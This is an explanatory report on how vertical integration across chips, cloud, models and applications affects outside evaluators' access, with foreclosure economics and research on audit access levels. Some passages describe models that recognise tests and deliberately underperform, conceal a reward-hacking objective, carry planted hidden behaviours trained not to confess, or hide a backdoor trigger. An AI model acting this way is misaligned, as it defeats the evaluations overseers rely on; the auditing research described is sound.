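# How vertical integration in the AI stack affects independent evaluation and oversight

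## The layers of AI and the outsiders who need access to them

Vertical integration means that one firm controls two or more successive stages in making and selling a product, such as a brewery that owns pubs. In artificial intelligence, the stages are chips, cloud computing, models and applications, together called the AI stack. Several of the largest technology companies now control two, three or all four stages through ownership, large shareholdings or long contracts.

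People outside those companies often need access to their models. Researchers who test models for dangers have to use them and sometimes examine their inner workings. Firms that sell software for filtering or monitoring AI have to connect it to a developer's model. A company that builds a medical assistant on another company's model depends on that model every day. An integrated firm can refuse these outsiders access or give them a worse version, and it may want to because it competes with them or prefers less scrutiny. When the outsider is a rival, economists call this foreclosure.

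### What each layer sells to the next

Chips are the bottom layer. Training a large model takes an enormous number of simple calculations done in parallel, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do well. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them using machines from specialised suppliers such as ASML. According to Narechania's *The AI Technology Stack*, Nvidia held more than 80% of the AI chip market as of January 2025. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design their own chips.

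Cloud companies buy chips in bulk, house them in data centres and rent out the computing power. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud dominate this layer. Switching between them is expensive and difficult because their services don't work well together.

Model developers are among cloud providers' biggest customers. They need computing power to train a model and to run it each time it answers someone. They sell use of the model. A customer's program sends text through an application programming interface (API) and receives the model's reply, and the customer pays by the amount of text. The customer never holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Some developers publish their weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without asking.

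Applications are the products people use, such as chatbots, coding tools and systems that draft a clinic's letters. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) cites an estimate that payments for access to models passed $37 billion in 2025, triple the 2024 figure. Nine in ten companies in one 2025 intake of the start-up incubator Y Combinator had built their business around AI from the start, and nearly all of those relied on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

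The big cloud companies do more than supply the layer above them. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, identify five roles that a cloud company can play at once towards a model developer: supplier of computing power, sales channel, investor, rival with its own models, and heavy user of AI in its other services.

### Ownership, investment and exclusive contracts

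Ownership is the simplest form of integration, and Google is the most complete example. It designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube. Meta runs data centres, trains models and puts them into its social networks. SpaceX joined this group when it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models. By May 2026 it had also signalled that it would probably buy Cursor, then the leading independent AI coding company.

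Investment can also tie companies together more loosely. A cloud company buys shares in a model developer, and the developer promises to spend heavily on that company's cloud. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 with two such investors. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the terms from the final prospectus. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether it uses the capacity or not. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a similar arrangement from November 2025, with investments of up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, and a $30 billion commitment by Anthropic to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

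Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from these sales. Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and may put their own computing needs, or those of its competitors, ahead of Anthropic's.

An exclusive contract can bind two firms more tightly than a shareholding, but only while both keep to it. Microsoft used to have such a contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion by June 30, 2026, according to 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026 the two companies changed the exclusive terms to let OpenAI offer its models on other platforms. Two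 months later Microsoft released seven models of its own. Amazon has invested $50 billion in OpenAI, for a stake of roughly 5% according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI still brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 30, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

| Firm | Main layers it owns | Main ties by investment or contract |
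|---|---|---|
| Google | Chips, cloud, models, applications | 13.4% of Anthropic; sells it cloud and chips |
| Amazon | Chips, cloud, models, applications | 14.6% of Anthropic; roughly 5% of OpenAI; sells cloud to both |
| Microsoft | Chips, cloud, models, applications | Large stake in OpenAI; smaller investment in Anthropic; sells cloud to both |
| Meta | Chips, data centres, models, applications | Integrated mainly by ownership |
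| OpenAI | Models, applications | Microsoft and Amazon are investors and cloud suppliers |
| Anthropic | Models, applications | Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors, cloud suppliers and resellers |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | Data centres, models, applications | Rents computing power to Anthropic |

As the last row shows, Anthropic runs part of its business on GPUs from SpaceX, whose Grok competes with Claude. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from capefearadvisors, puts the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

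The cloud companies' shares in Anthropic and OpenAI do not give them control of either developer. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single share of a special class. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 27%, though later share sales may have diluted it, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Any influence the cloud companies have over these developers probably comes from supplying computing power and bringing in customers.

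### Evaluators, toolmakers and deployers

An independent evaluator is an organisation that tests a model or a developer's safety practices and that the developer does not control. Examples include METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Governments also have evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits both with finding safety problems that developers then addressed before release. An evaluator needs access to the version of the model it wants to test, early enough for the results to matter. It also needs some knowledge of how the developer built the model and the freedom to publish its findings. The developer gets little revenue in return, and the findings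 may well be unfavourable.

Makers of safety tools sell or publish separate software that tests, filters or monitors models. One product might sit between a company's staff and a chatbot to stop customer records from leaking. Another might track an AI agent's actions and raise an alarm when the agent strays from its task. These tools need a stable connection to the model and access to the text going in and out, and some work better with access to the model's internal signals too. Their makers can end up competing with a filter that the model developer includes in the price of the model.

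An independent deployer builds a product on a model it does not own. It needs continued access to the model, at a price, speed and quality comparable to what the supplier's own applications get, and some assurance that the supplier will not study its traffic and copy the product. Anthropic sells access to Claude and also sells Claude Code, a coding agent, so a start-up that builds a coding agent on Claude buys its main input from a competitor.

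The deployer also has a stake in the evaluator's access. A hospital supplier can test its own software thoroughly and still know little about the model inside it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the underlying model.

### Audits and levels of access

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the difference affects what an outsider has to ask for. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. They define verification as confirming a particular claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training. An audit, in their definition, is a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the information is accurate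 or that the organisation meets a standard. For example, someone who checks whether a model can write a computer virus is evaluating it. An auditor would also check whether the company ran the tests it had promised and whether the results reached the person who approved the release.

Oversight is broader than evaluation or auditing because it also includes the regulators, courts, boards and others who can make a company act on the findings.

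The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. With black-box access, an evaluator writes inputs for the system and studies the outputs, which is enough to run a set of test questions or try attacks by hand. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which can guide a search for prompts that produce harmful answers.

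White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, its activations (the signals inside the network as it runs) and its gradients, which show how a small change to any of these values would alter the output. An evaluator can then trace a behaviour to its internal causes, or fine-tune the model (train it further) to check for dormant dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto" version, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model remotely but cannot copy the weights.

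Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. It is a separate kind of access rather than a higher level, so somebody with the full weights may still not know how the developer chose the training data.

The term "white-box access" has no settled definition. Casper and colleagues class training data as outside-the-box information, while Brundage and colleagues count it as part of white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code but typically not the data. So when a developer says it gave an evaluator "white-box access", the term alone doesn't establish whether the evaluator could see the training data. The same paper also suggests that developers are cautious partly because stronger access brings outsiders closer to being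 able to rebuild the system. How much access an audit needs is still disputed.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose five researchers at a small nonprofit want to know whether a new closed-weight model can break into a company's computer network without human help. They build a simulated network, write 500 tasks, and then start asking for the access they need.

Outsiders who test a model's ability to hack need an account, either from the developer or through a cloud company that resells the model. If the model is not yet on sale, they need an invitation. If it is on sale, the terms of use may well forbid hacking, and thousands of attempted break-ins look exactly like abuse. Without a written exemption, the testers risk losing the account partway through the test.

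The researchers also want two versions of the model. The public version refuses most of the tasks, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done them. The researchers therefore want a variant with minimal safeguards, which developers keep for their own tests and call "helpful-only". They want the public version too, to learn whether its safeguards hold. They need the developer to leave both unchanged until the test is over, or the early and late results will describe different models.

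Rate limits can determine whether the test happens at all. If researchers run each of 500 tasks 20 times, and each run uses 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the test uses two billion tokens. At a limit of a million tokens a minute, it takes about 33 hours. At 50,000 a minute, it takes almost four weeks, and the developer may have released the model by then.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer can withhold this text or supply only a summary. If the model fails a task, the full text may show whether it lacked the skill or recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which the final answer alone may not reveal. The researchers would also like logs that only the developer can provide, to find out whether its monitoring detected the attacks.

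Up to this point, the developer's machines have done most of the computation. If the researchers want to fine-tune the model, somebody has to provide GPUs in a place secure enough that the weights cannot leak, which in practice probably means the developer's own systems or those of its cloud supplier. With open weights, the researchers could have avoided most of the earlier requests, but they would still need access to GPUs because a large model requires a lot of hardware.

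Last, they want to publish. Their contract may give the developer time to review the report, or a redaction right, which lets the developer remove material. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as custom, with terms the public rarely sees, and find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of work that uses non-public information.

### Integration, or control of the model?

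The model's developer controls nearly all of these permissions, and would even if it owned nothing else. A company with no cloud or chips of its own can hide reasoning text or withhold a report just as easily as Google can. The evaluators' difficulties may therefore come from developers' control of their own models and have little to do with vertical integration.

Integration could still make it harder for outsiders to get access in two ways. When the firm that controls a model also controls the hardware an outsider would run it on or the marketplace that sells it, the firm can refuse access at a second point. A firm with its own coding tool or safety filter can also have a motive to refuse, because it has a product to protect from the people it supplies. The firm seems to have more reason to restrict deployers and toolmakers, who compete with it, than evaluators, who mostly do not.

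Published opinions on integration differ mainly about how it affects businesses. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare model providers to the internet companies that throttled rival video services, and want a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed and quality. Meyers and Bourreau judged in June 2025 that the big cloud providers' influence had so far helped competition on balance by making it easier for new developers to enter the market, and found limited evidence that it had unduly constrained those developers' choices. Neither pair's work is wholly independent of the industry, since Google donates to the Brookings Institution, which published the first piece, and Amazon and Microsoft supported the project behind the second.

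A clean comparison is hard to find because every developer in the table is integrated to some degree. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on others for much of their computing power, sell applications that compete with their own customers. It is still possible to compare firms that own more of the stack with firms that own less, and to check whether a firm treated outsiders differently after it moved into a new layer. The right remedy depends on whether integration or control of the model is what limits outsiders' access. If integration is the cause, a rule that keeps a model's owner out of the markets that depend on it might help. If the cause is control of the model, researchers would still lack the same access after the firm was broken up, and only a duty on the developer to grant access would help.

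## When a firm gains by shutting out those who depend on it

The Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers who criticised much of American antitrust law from the 1960s onwards, argued that a firm that controls an input its competitors need usually gains nothing by refusing to sell it to them. Most later work on foreclosure starts by dropping one of the assumptions behind that argument.

### One monopoly profit

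Suppose one developer has the only model good enough for legal work, and several equally capable firms build legal assistants on it. The most profitable price for an assistant is $100 a month. Each customer costs the developer $20 a month to serve, and the assistant firms spend another $30. If those firms compete so hard that they sell at cost, the developer can charge them $70 per customer for access. They then sell at $100, and the developer keeps $50 per customer.

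If the developer launches its own assistant and cuts the others off, it takes in $100, spends $50 and keeps $50, as before. A higher access fee wouldn't have helped either, because it would push the retail price above $100, and the developer would lose more from reduced sales than it gained from the higher fee. *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (Riordan, 2005) gives the general rule that the supplier sets a wholesale price of P(Q*) − c, where P(Q*) is the retail price at the most profitable quantity and c is the retailers' own cost per unit.

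A developer could lose money by cutting off the firms that depend on it. If one of them makes a better assistant than the developer does, customers will pay more for it, and the developer can collect part of the difference through the access fee.

The argument depends on some fairly strict conditions:

- The supplier's monopoly is secure against new entrants.
- The firms it supplies compete away their own profits, or the supplier can take those profits through a fixed fee and prevent resale.
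- Each unit of the final product uses a fixed amount of the input.
- The supplier can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and stand by it.
- Customers can trust the supplier not to give a competitor a better deal later.
- No regulator holds down the price of access.

Several of these conditions fit AI models badly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing models, deployers can send easy questions to a cheaper model, and large customers can bargain.

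Riordan describes a 1992 paper in which Grimm, Winston and Evans tested the argument on American railways. They looked at routes where one railway controlled the line from A to B while others competed with it from B to C. If the monopolist could take the whole profit on the first stretch, competition on the second would make no difference to anyone shipping from A to C. But those shippers did significantly better where more railways competed. Riordan suggests that regulators may have capped the monopolist's rates, or that it could not dictate terms to the other railways.

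### Raising a rival's costs

A firm can also profit from harming competitors that stay in business. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, contrast this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss and hopes to recover the money once its competitor has gone. Raising a competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, because the competitor cuts its output and the firm can raise its price or take more of the market. One of their examples is an industry-wide wage agreement, which costs small, labour-intensive firms more than a large, mechanised one.

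The strategy is profitable if it raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. For example, if a new requirement adds $10 to small competitors' average cost and the market price rises by $6 as a result, a dominant firm gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than $6. Salop and Scheffman accept the Chicago argument for a pure monopolist whose customers use its input in fixed proportions, but they think few industries meet those conditions.

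Salop and Scheffman (1987) extended the analysis to firms that buy more of an input than they need, which drives up the price for everyone else. A firm that makes some of the input itself is partly protected from the increase. A company that designs its own AI chips and also buys heavily from Nvidia would be in that position.

Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990) applied similar reasoning to mergers in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*. In their model, one of two suppliers merges with one of two manufacturers and stops selling to the other manufacturer, which now has only one place to buy. The remaining supplier raises its price, and the merged firm gains because its competitor's costs have gone up.

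Critics objected that the merged firm would find it hard to keep refusing to sell to its competitor. It could slightly undercut the remaining supplier and take the sale, and if both suppliers reason this way, the price never rises. Riordan lists several ways around this. The firm can build a reputation for refusing, or design its product so that it doesn't work with the competitor's. The temptation is also weaker when the two suppliers' products differ, because a small price cut then wins little business. This is probably true of language models, which differ in what they do well. However, the manufacturer left outside can respond by merging with the remaining supplier.

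### Secret discounts and scarce supplies

Even a pure monopolist may have a reason to shut out customers if they don't trust it. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) worked out the theory, and *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) compares the problem to franchising, where a buyer won't pay much for a franchise if the company may license another shop next door.

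Suppose a product sells for $120 minus one dollar for every unit on the market, and that making and selling it costs nothing. A monopolist earns the most, $3,600, by selling 60 units at $60 each. It could do this through two retailers, selling each 30 units for $1,800. But once the first retailer has agreed, the monopolist can secretly sell the second 45 units instead of 30. With 75 units on the market, the price falls to $45. The second retailer takes in $2,025, so it will pay up to $225 more than the original $1,800, while the first takes in $1,350 on goods that cost it $1,800.

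Retailers who expect this won't pay $1,800. In the outcome Rey and Tirole consider most plausible, each buys 40 units, the price is $40, and the monopolist collects only $3,200. If it merges with one retailer and stops supplying the other, it gets the full $3,600, because any further sale would reduce its own shop's profit. Consumers then pay $60 instead of $40. As the Chicago School said, there is only one monopoly profit to earn, but the monopolist needs foreclosure to collect all of it.

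Rey and Tirole conclude that regulators can restore a monopolist's power by requiring it to offer all customers the same terms, because the rule prevents the secret discounts that undermine that power. Model developers publish prices for API access, which probably makes their motive to shut out customers weaker than in the textbook case, although they can still agree private discounts with large customers.

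Hart and Tirole also consider shortages. When suppliers can't make enough for everyone, a manufacturer may merge with one of them to secure its output, leaving other manufacturers without enough. Those manufacturers may then merge with the remaining suppliers to protect themselves. This case fits computing power better than it fits access to a finished model. Anthropic has warned investors of the same risk, that its cloud suppliers may put their own needs first.

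### What integration saves

Integration can also lower prices. Suppose demand is the same as before, and a monopoly supplier sells to a single retailer at a fixed price per unit. The supplier charges $60, the retailer adds its own margin and charges $90, and they sell 30 units. Together they make $2,700. If they merge, they sell 60 units at $60 and make $3,600. The merged firm earns more and customers pay less because the price now includes only one margin. Economists call this the elimination of double marginalisation.

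A merger isn't always necessary to lower prices, because the supplier could instead sell at cost and charge the retailer a fixed fee. A merger also may not lower all prices. Slade (2020), in *Vertical Mergers*, cites Luco and Marshall's study of Coca-Cola and PepsiCo buying their bottlers. Coke and Pepsi became cheaper, but Dr Pepper drinks from the same bottlers became more expensive, because the bottlers now earned more by selling their owners' brands.

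*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a model developer and a company that adapts its model for users. In the paper's two-period economic model, a merger removes the fee between the two firms, so the merged firm invests more in adapting the AI model at first. But the merger also commits the firm to that AI model, even if a competitor later offers one that is cheaper to adapt. The merger benefits the firms and their users when experience with an AI model makes adapting it much cheaper later, but it can leave them worse off when experience helps little.

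Firms also integrate for other reasons. Common ownership can protect an investment that a separate supplier wouldn't risk, or help two businesses share knowledge. In a 2014 study that Slade reviews, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson found that about half of upstream plants in integrated American manufacturers shipped nothing to the company's own downstream plants. Foreclosure and double margins can't have mattered much in those cases.

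Most studies that compare integrated with separate firms find the integrated ones more efficient. Slade warns that many of these studies cover fairly competitive industries, such as fast food, clothing and hotels, where authorities rarely challenge a merger. Much of the evidence of foreclosure comes from cable television. The cable operator Time Warner kept many Turner Broadcasting channels off its systems before the two companies merged. Afterwards it carried more of them and dropped rival channels in many markets. In a 2018 study of regional sports channels, Crawford and colleagues found that viewers gained from integration on average but lost in some places.

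Evidence from other industries is mixed. Riordan reports that concrete prices tended to fall as local cement and concrete firms integrated, but that an integrated oil refiner charged more for wholesale petrol in cities where it competed more with independent stations. Slade discusses a study of many industries by Boehm and Sonntag, which found that supply relationships were more likely to break after the supplier merged with one of the customer's competitors. The study did not measure any savings that might have offset the harm.

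Lafontaine and Slade (2021) conclude that the evidence is too thin to presume either harm or benefit from the purely vertical part of a merger. Beck and Morton (2021) note in *Evaluating the Evidence on Vertical Mergers* that the main surveys were by then more than ten years old and drew on early studies that often found benefits. Slade still expects most of the harmful mergers to involve large firms in concentrated markets, many of them in technology, media and telecommunications. The biggest companies in the AI stack fit that description.

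### When refusal pays

A firm that supplies a rival earns something from each of the rival's customers. If it stops, it loses that income but wins some of the customers for its own product. Refusal pays when

(share of the rival's customers who switch to the firm's own product) × (profit per customer there) > access profit lost per customer.

Suppose a developer makes a $2 profit from selling model access for each customer of an independent coding tool, and a $10 profit on each customer of its own tool. The independent tool has 1,000 customers, so supplying it earns the developer $2,000. If the developer cuts off access, it breaks even when 200 of those customers, or 20%, switch to its own tool. It gains $1,000 if 300 switch and loses $1,000 if only 100 do.

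The share of customers who switch depends heavily on whether the rival can find another supplier. If the independent tool can move to a different model within a few days, most of its customers will stay, and the developer will have given up its access income for little gain.

Raising the access profit to $5 would lift the threshold to 50%, because the firm would lose more by refusing access. A regulator who forces the access price down therefore makes refusal more attractive. Rey and Tirole warn that a firm under such a price cap may instead delay connections or lower their quality.

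Worse service can also be less risky for the developer than refusal. Suppose slower responses drive away 100 of the 1,000 customers, and 30 of them choose the developer's own tool. The developer gains $300, loses $200 and keeps collecting fees from the other 900. The threshold is still 20%, but it now applies only to the customers who leave, and the developer loses at most $200 if too few of them choose its tool.

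Owning only part of a developer weakens the incentive to shut out its rivals. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so $10 of profit at Anthropic is worth $1.34 to Google as a shareholder. With the figures above, Google would lose money by refusing cloud services to another developer to benefit Anthropic, even if all of that developer's customers switched to Claude. Google would need a further gain, such as more sales of its own Gemini models or more cloud spending by Anthropic.

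A developer may gain by shutting out deployers and toolmakers because it can win their customers. An independent evaluator has no customers to win, so the developer doesn't have this reason to refuse it access.

### Ability, incentive and effect

Competition authorities include this calculation in a three-part test. They ask whether the firm could harm its rivals by withholding the input, whether it would gain from doing so, and whether competition would suffer as a result. The European Commission's 2008 guidelines on non-horizontal mergers set out these questions in that order.

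The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reasoned in much the same way when News Corp bought 34% of the satellite broadcaster DirecTV in 2003, a case Riordan describes. News Corp owned regional sports channels that cable companies also needed, and fans had no close substitute for their own team's games. News Corp could therefore hurt cable companies by withdrawing the channels.

To judge News Corp's incentive to withhold channels from DirecTV's rivals, the FCC compared the fees and advertising income News Corp would lose with its share of the profit from viewers who moved to DirecTV. Withholding a channel permanently would lose money, but withdrawing it for a month might be profitable if viewers who left were slow to go back. The threat alone could also win News Corp higher fees. Riordan finds part of this reasoning odd, since viewers who are slow to switch back should also be slow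 to leave.

The FCC expected cable companies to pass higher fees on to subscribers, and it doubted that savings from removing double margins would make up for this. It approved the deal on condition that News Corp offer its channels on non-discriminatory terms and accept arbitration in some disputes.

The same questions would suit a dispute between a model developer and a company that builds on its model, but they suit an evaluator's complaint less well. If a developer turns away a nonprofit that wants to test its model for dangerous abilities, the public would know less about the model, but competition may be unaffected, in which case a test of harm to competition would find none.

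### A model of worse service for rivals

Besanson's working paper *The Inference Bottleneck* (April 2026) applies foreclosure theory to companies that sell access to AI models. It focuses on quality discrimination, in which a provider gives outsiders slower or less reliable service, lower limits on text length, or fewer features than it gives its own application.

The setting has one provider, which sells access to a number of identical rivals and also runs its own application. The quality of an application depends partly on the service it gets from the underlying model and partly on its maker's own work. The provider sets the access price and everyone's level of service, on a scale from 0 to 1, and better service costs it more. Rivals see the terms and decide whether to enter. Users then choose among the applications by quality and price. Besanson derives this equation for the gap between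 the service that the provider gives itself and the service it gives a rival:

gap = (1/γ) × { α × m × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] − pρη/q }

Here α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model's service, m is the provider's profit margin on its own application, and s_U and s are the market shares of that application and of each rival. p is the access price, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, and η measures how strongly entry responds to service quality. q is the rival's level of service, and γ sets how fast the cost of good service rises. The terms before the minus sign are the provider's gain from attracting users to its own application, and the last term is the access income it would lose as rivals leave. This is the same trade-off as in the switching calculation.

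If market shares stay fixed, the gap widens when the model's service matters more to users or when the provider's own application is more profitable. It narrows when access is more expensive, when rivals leave more readily or when good service costs more to provide. More rivals could widen or narrow it. Part of any gap comes from the provider improving its own application, so a positive gap alone does not mean that the provider has made anyone else's service worse.

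Besanson also gives figures for four companies, including gaps of 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI. These gaps don't follow from the equation. For Google, Besanson sets α at 0.8, the margin at 0.4, 1/γ at 1 and the number of rivals at 20. Multiplying α by the margin gives 0.32. With 20 rivals, the market-share terms can't exceed 0.2625, which they reach when Google has half the market and the rivals split the rest equally. The gap is therefore at most 0.084 before the subtraction, which lowers it by at least 0.0375.

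The result gets worse if we also solve for the rivals' service level. Rivals then get about 0.19 and Google's own application gets at most 0.08, so Google would serve its competitors better than itself. OpenAI's 0.20 is also impossible, because Besanson's values for OpenAI allow at most 0.15 with any number of rivals. Part of the problem may be the margin of 0.4, which looks like an ordinary profit rate, whereas the pricing rule in Besanson's model implies a margin of at least 1.

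Besanson describes the numbers as illustrative. Readers cannot reconstruct the gaps from the published tables, although Besanson says they can. That leaves little support for the ranking of companies or for the estimate of $66 billion a year in lost welfare, which takes the gaps as given. The directions of the effects are still usable because they come from the form of the equation.

Besanson also states that Microsoft has no foundation model of its own. That was already wrong in April 2026, because Microsoft had introduced MAI-1-preview, a language model it trained itself, in August 2025. The paper also lists Microsoft among Anthropic's direct competitors in foundation models.

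The assumption of a single provider matters more. Besanson defends it by arguing that many business customers depend on one model in practice, but accepts that software for switching between models weakens the incentive to discriminate. But competition between providers may not remove the problem. In *Upstream Competition between Vertically Integrated Firms*, Bourreau, Hombert and colleagues (2010) show that several integrated firms selling an identical input can still charge more than the input costs them. They find this more likely when the firms and their customers compete fiercely for final buyers.

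Two extensions cover changes over time and restricted models. In the first, a provider treats everyone equally while rivals build their products around its model. Once switching has become expensive, the provider lowers their service until they are only just willing to stay. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from a shortage of computing power. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a provider's own application and its API at the same time of day, over several months. As of April 2026, nobody had systematically published such measurements.

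The other extension covers providers that reserve their best model for selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about twelve partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and sold the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. Besanson argues that a provider gains more from such a restriction the wider the gap between the two models and the more customers it excludes. The proof counts the users the provider wins from excluded rivals but leaves out the fees those rivals would have paid for the better model, so it covers only half of the switching calculation.

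Besanson accepts that a restriction can benefit the public if the model is dangerous enough. Anthropic's partners also included Google and Microsoft, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hold competitors back.

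## How much access an audit needs

A developer that keeps its model's weights secret has power over evaluators only if they need the weights. While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. But Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which allows only such testing, is not enough for a rigorous audit.

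### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that a model has far more possible inputs than anyone could test. An evaluator who only sends prompts can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but can't prove that there are none. Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains three particular words in a row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion such sequences, so random prompting will almost certainly miss the right one. An evaluator with access to the model's gradients can work out which changes to a prompt make the bad behaviour more likely and search in that direction. They can also alter the model's activations instead of the prompt, because some failures are easier to provoke that way.

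Internal access can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that may adjust its answers to the user's politics. Prompting can only produce examples for or against this. An evaluator with access to the model's internal activations can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, although the classifier may be too weak to find it.

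Evaluators can do some of this work on an open-weight model in place of the one they are auditing. Researchers have used the gradients of such models to build attacks that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights they did not have.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues compared levels of access in a game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored and to conceal that it did so, then asked four teams to find the hidden objective. Three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only an API (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). One API team is a very small sample, and because the successful teams had both weights and data, the result can't show which of the two they needed.

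Internal access did worse in a much larger test by Sheshadri and colleagues. They made 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a covert preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It has a second model write many varied text openings for the target model to continue. Tools that used activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than plain chat on models with the tougher training against confession.

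The agent in these tests was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often failed to use what its tools found, so a more capable investigator might get more from the activations. Several members of the team work at Anthropic, which sells closed models, but they have published the test models for others to check. The best black-box tools also required more access than a customer account usually offers. They wrote the start of the model's reply for it or dropped the chat format, and a public API may allow neither.

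Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) makes a newer argument for internal access. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends.

### Access, information and time

A developer can give evaluators extensive access to a model but too little time to use it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats use of the model, information about it and time separately, then combines them into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before.

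| Level | Use of the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, a version without refusals, full reasoning text, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, safety measures | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, control of sampling, filter responses | Detailed test methods, settings used in deployment | At least 20 |
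| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning methods, direct access to filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 |

This scheme classes fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. Its black-box level is also broad. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text. Ordinary customers get neither, but the scheme classes both their access and METR's as black-box.

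Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet used white-box access to evaluate a closed model. Evaluators may also have little time, as when Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues think that one kind of access generally can't replace another. They argue that an evaluator with the full training data would still find it very hard to detect a hidden trigger by prompting alone. But they allow that word probabilities can partly make up for a short test. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 3% of the time, an evaluator who can see the probabilities can read that rate at once, instead of asking hundreds of times to measure it from text alone.

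### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues measured such trade-offs in November 2026. Their auditor is a "probe", a small neural network that learns the audit from examples to which the researchers know the answer. They varied three resources:

- Access starts with the model's final output, then adds its raw score or word probabilities, then its hidden layers, working back from the output towards the input.
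- Data is the number of queries or transcripts.
- Computing power is the size of the probe.

They trained and tested probes at every combination of the three, with 64 runs for each.

The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, each with five inputs and a yes-or-no output, and kept 253 for the final test. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the model's responses. For all but the smaller probes, using 100 queries instead of 4 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs.

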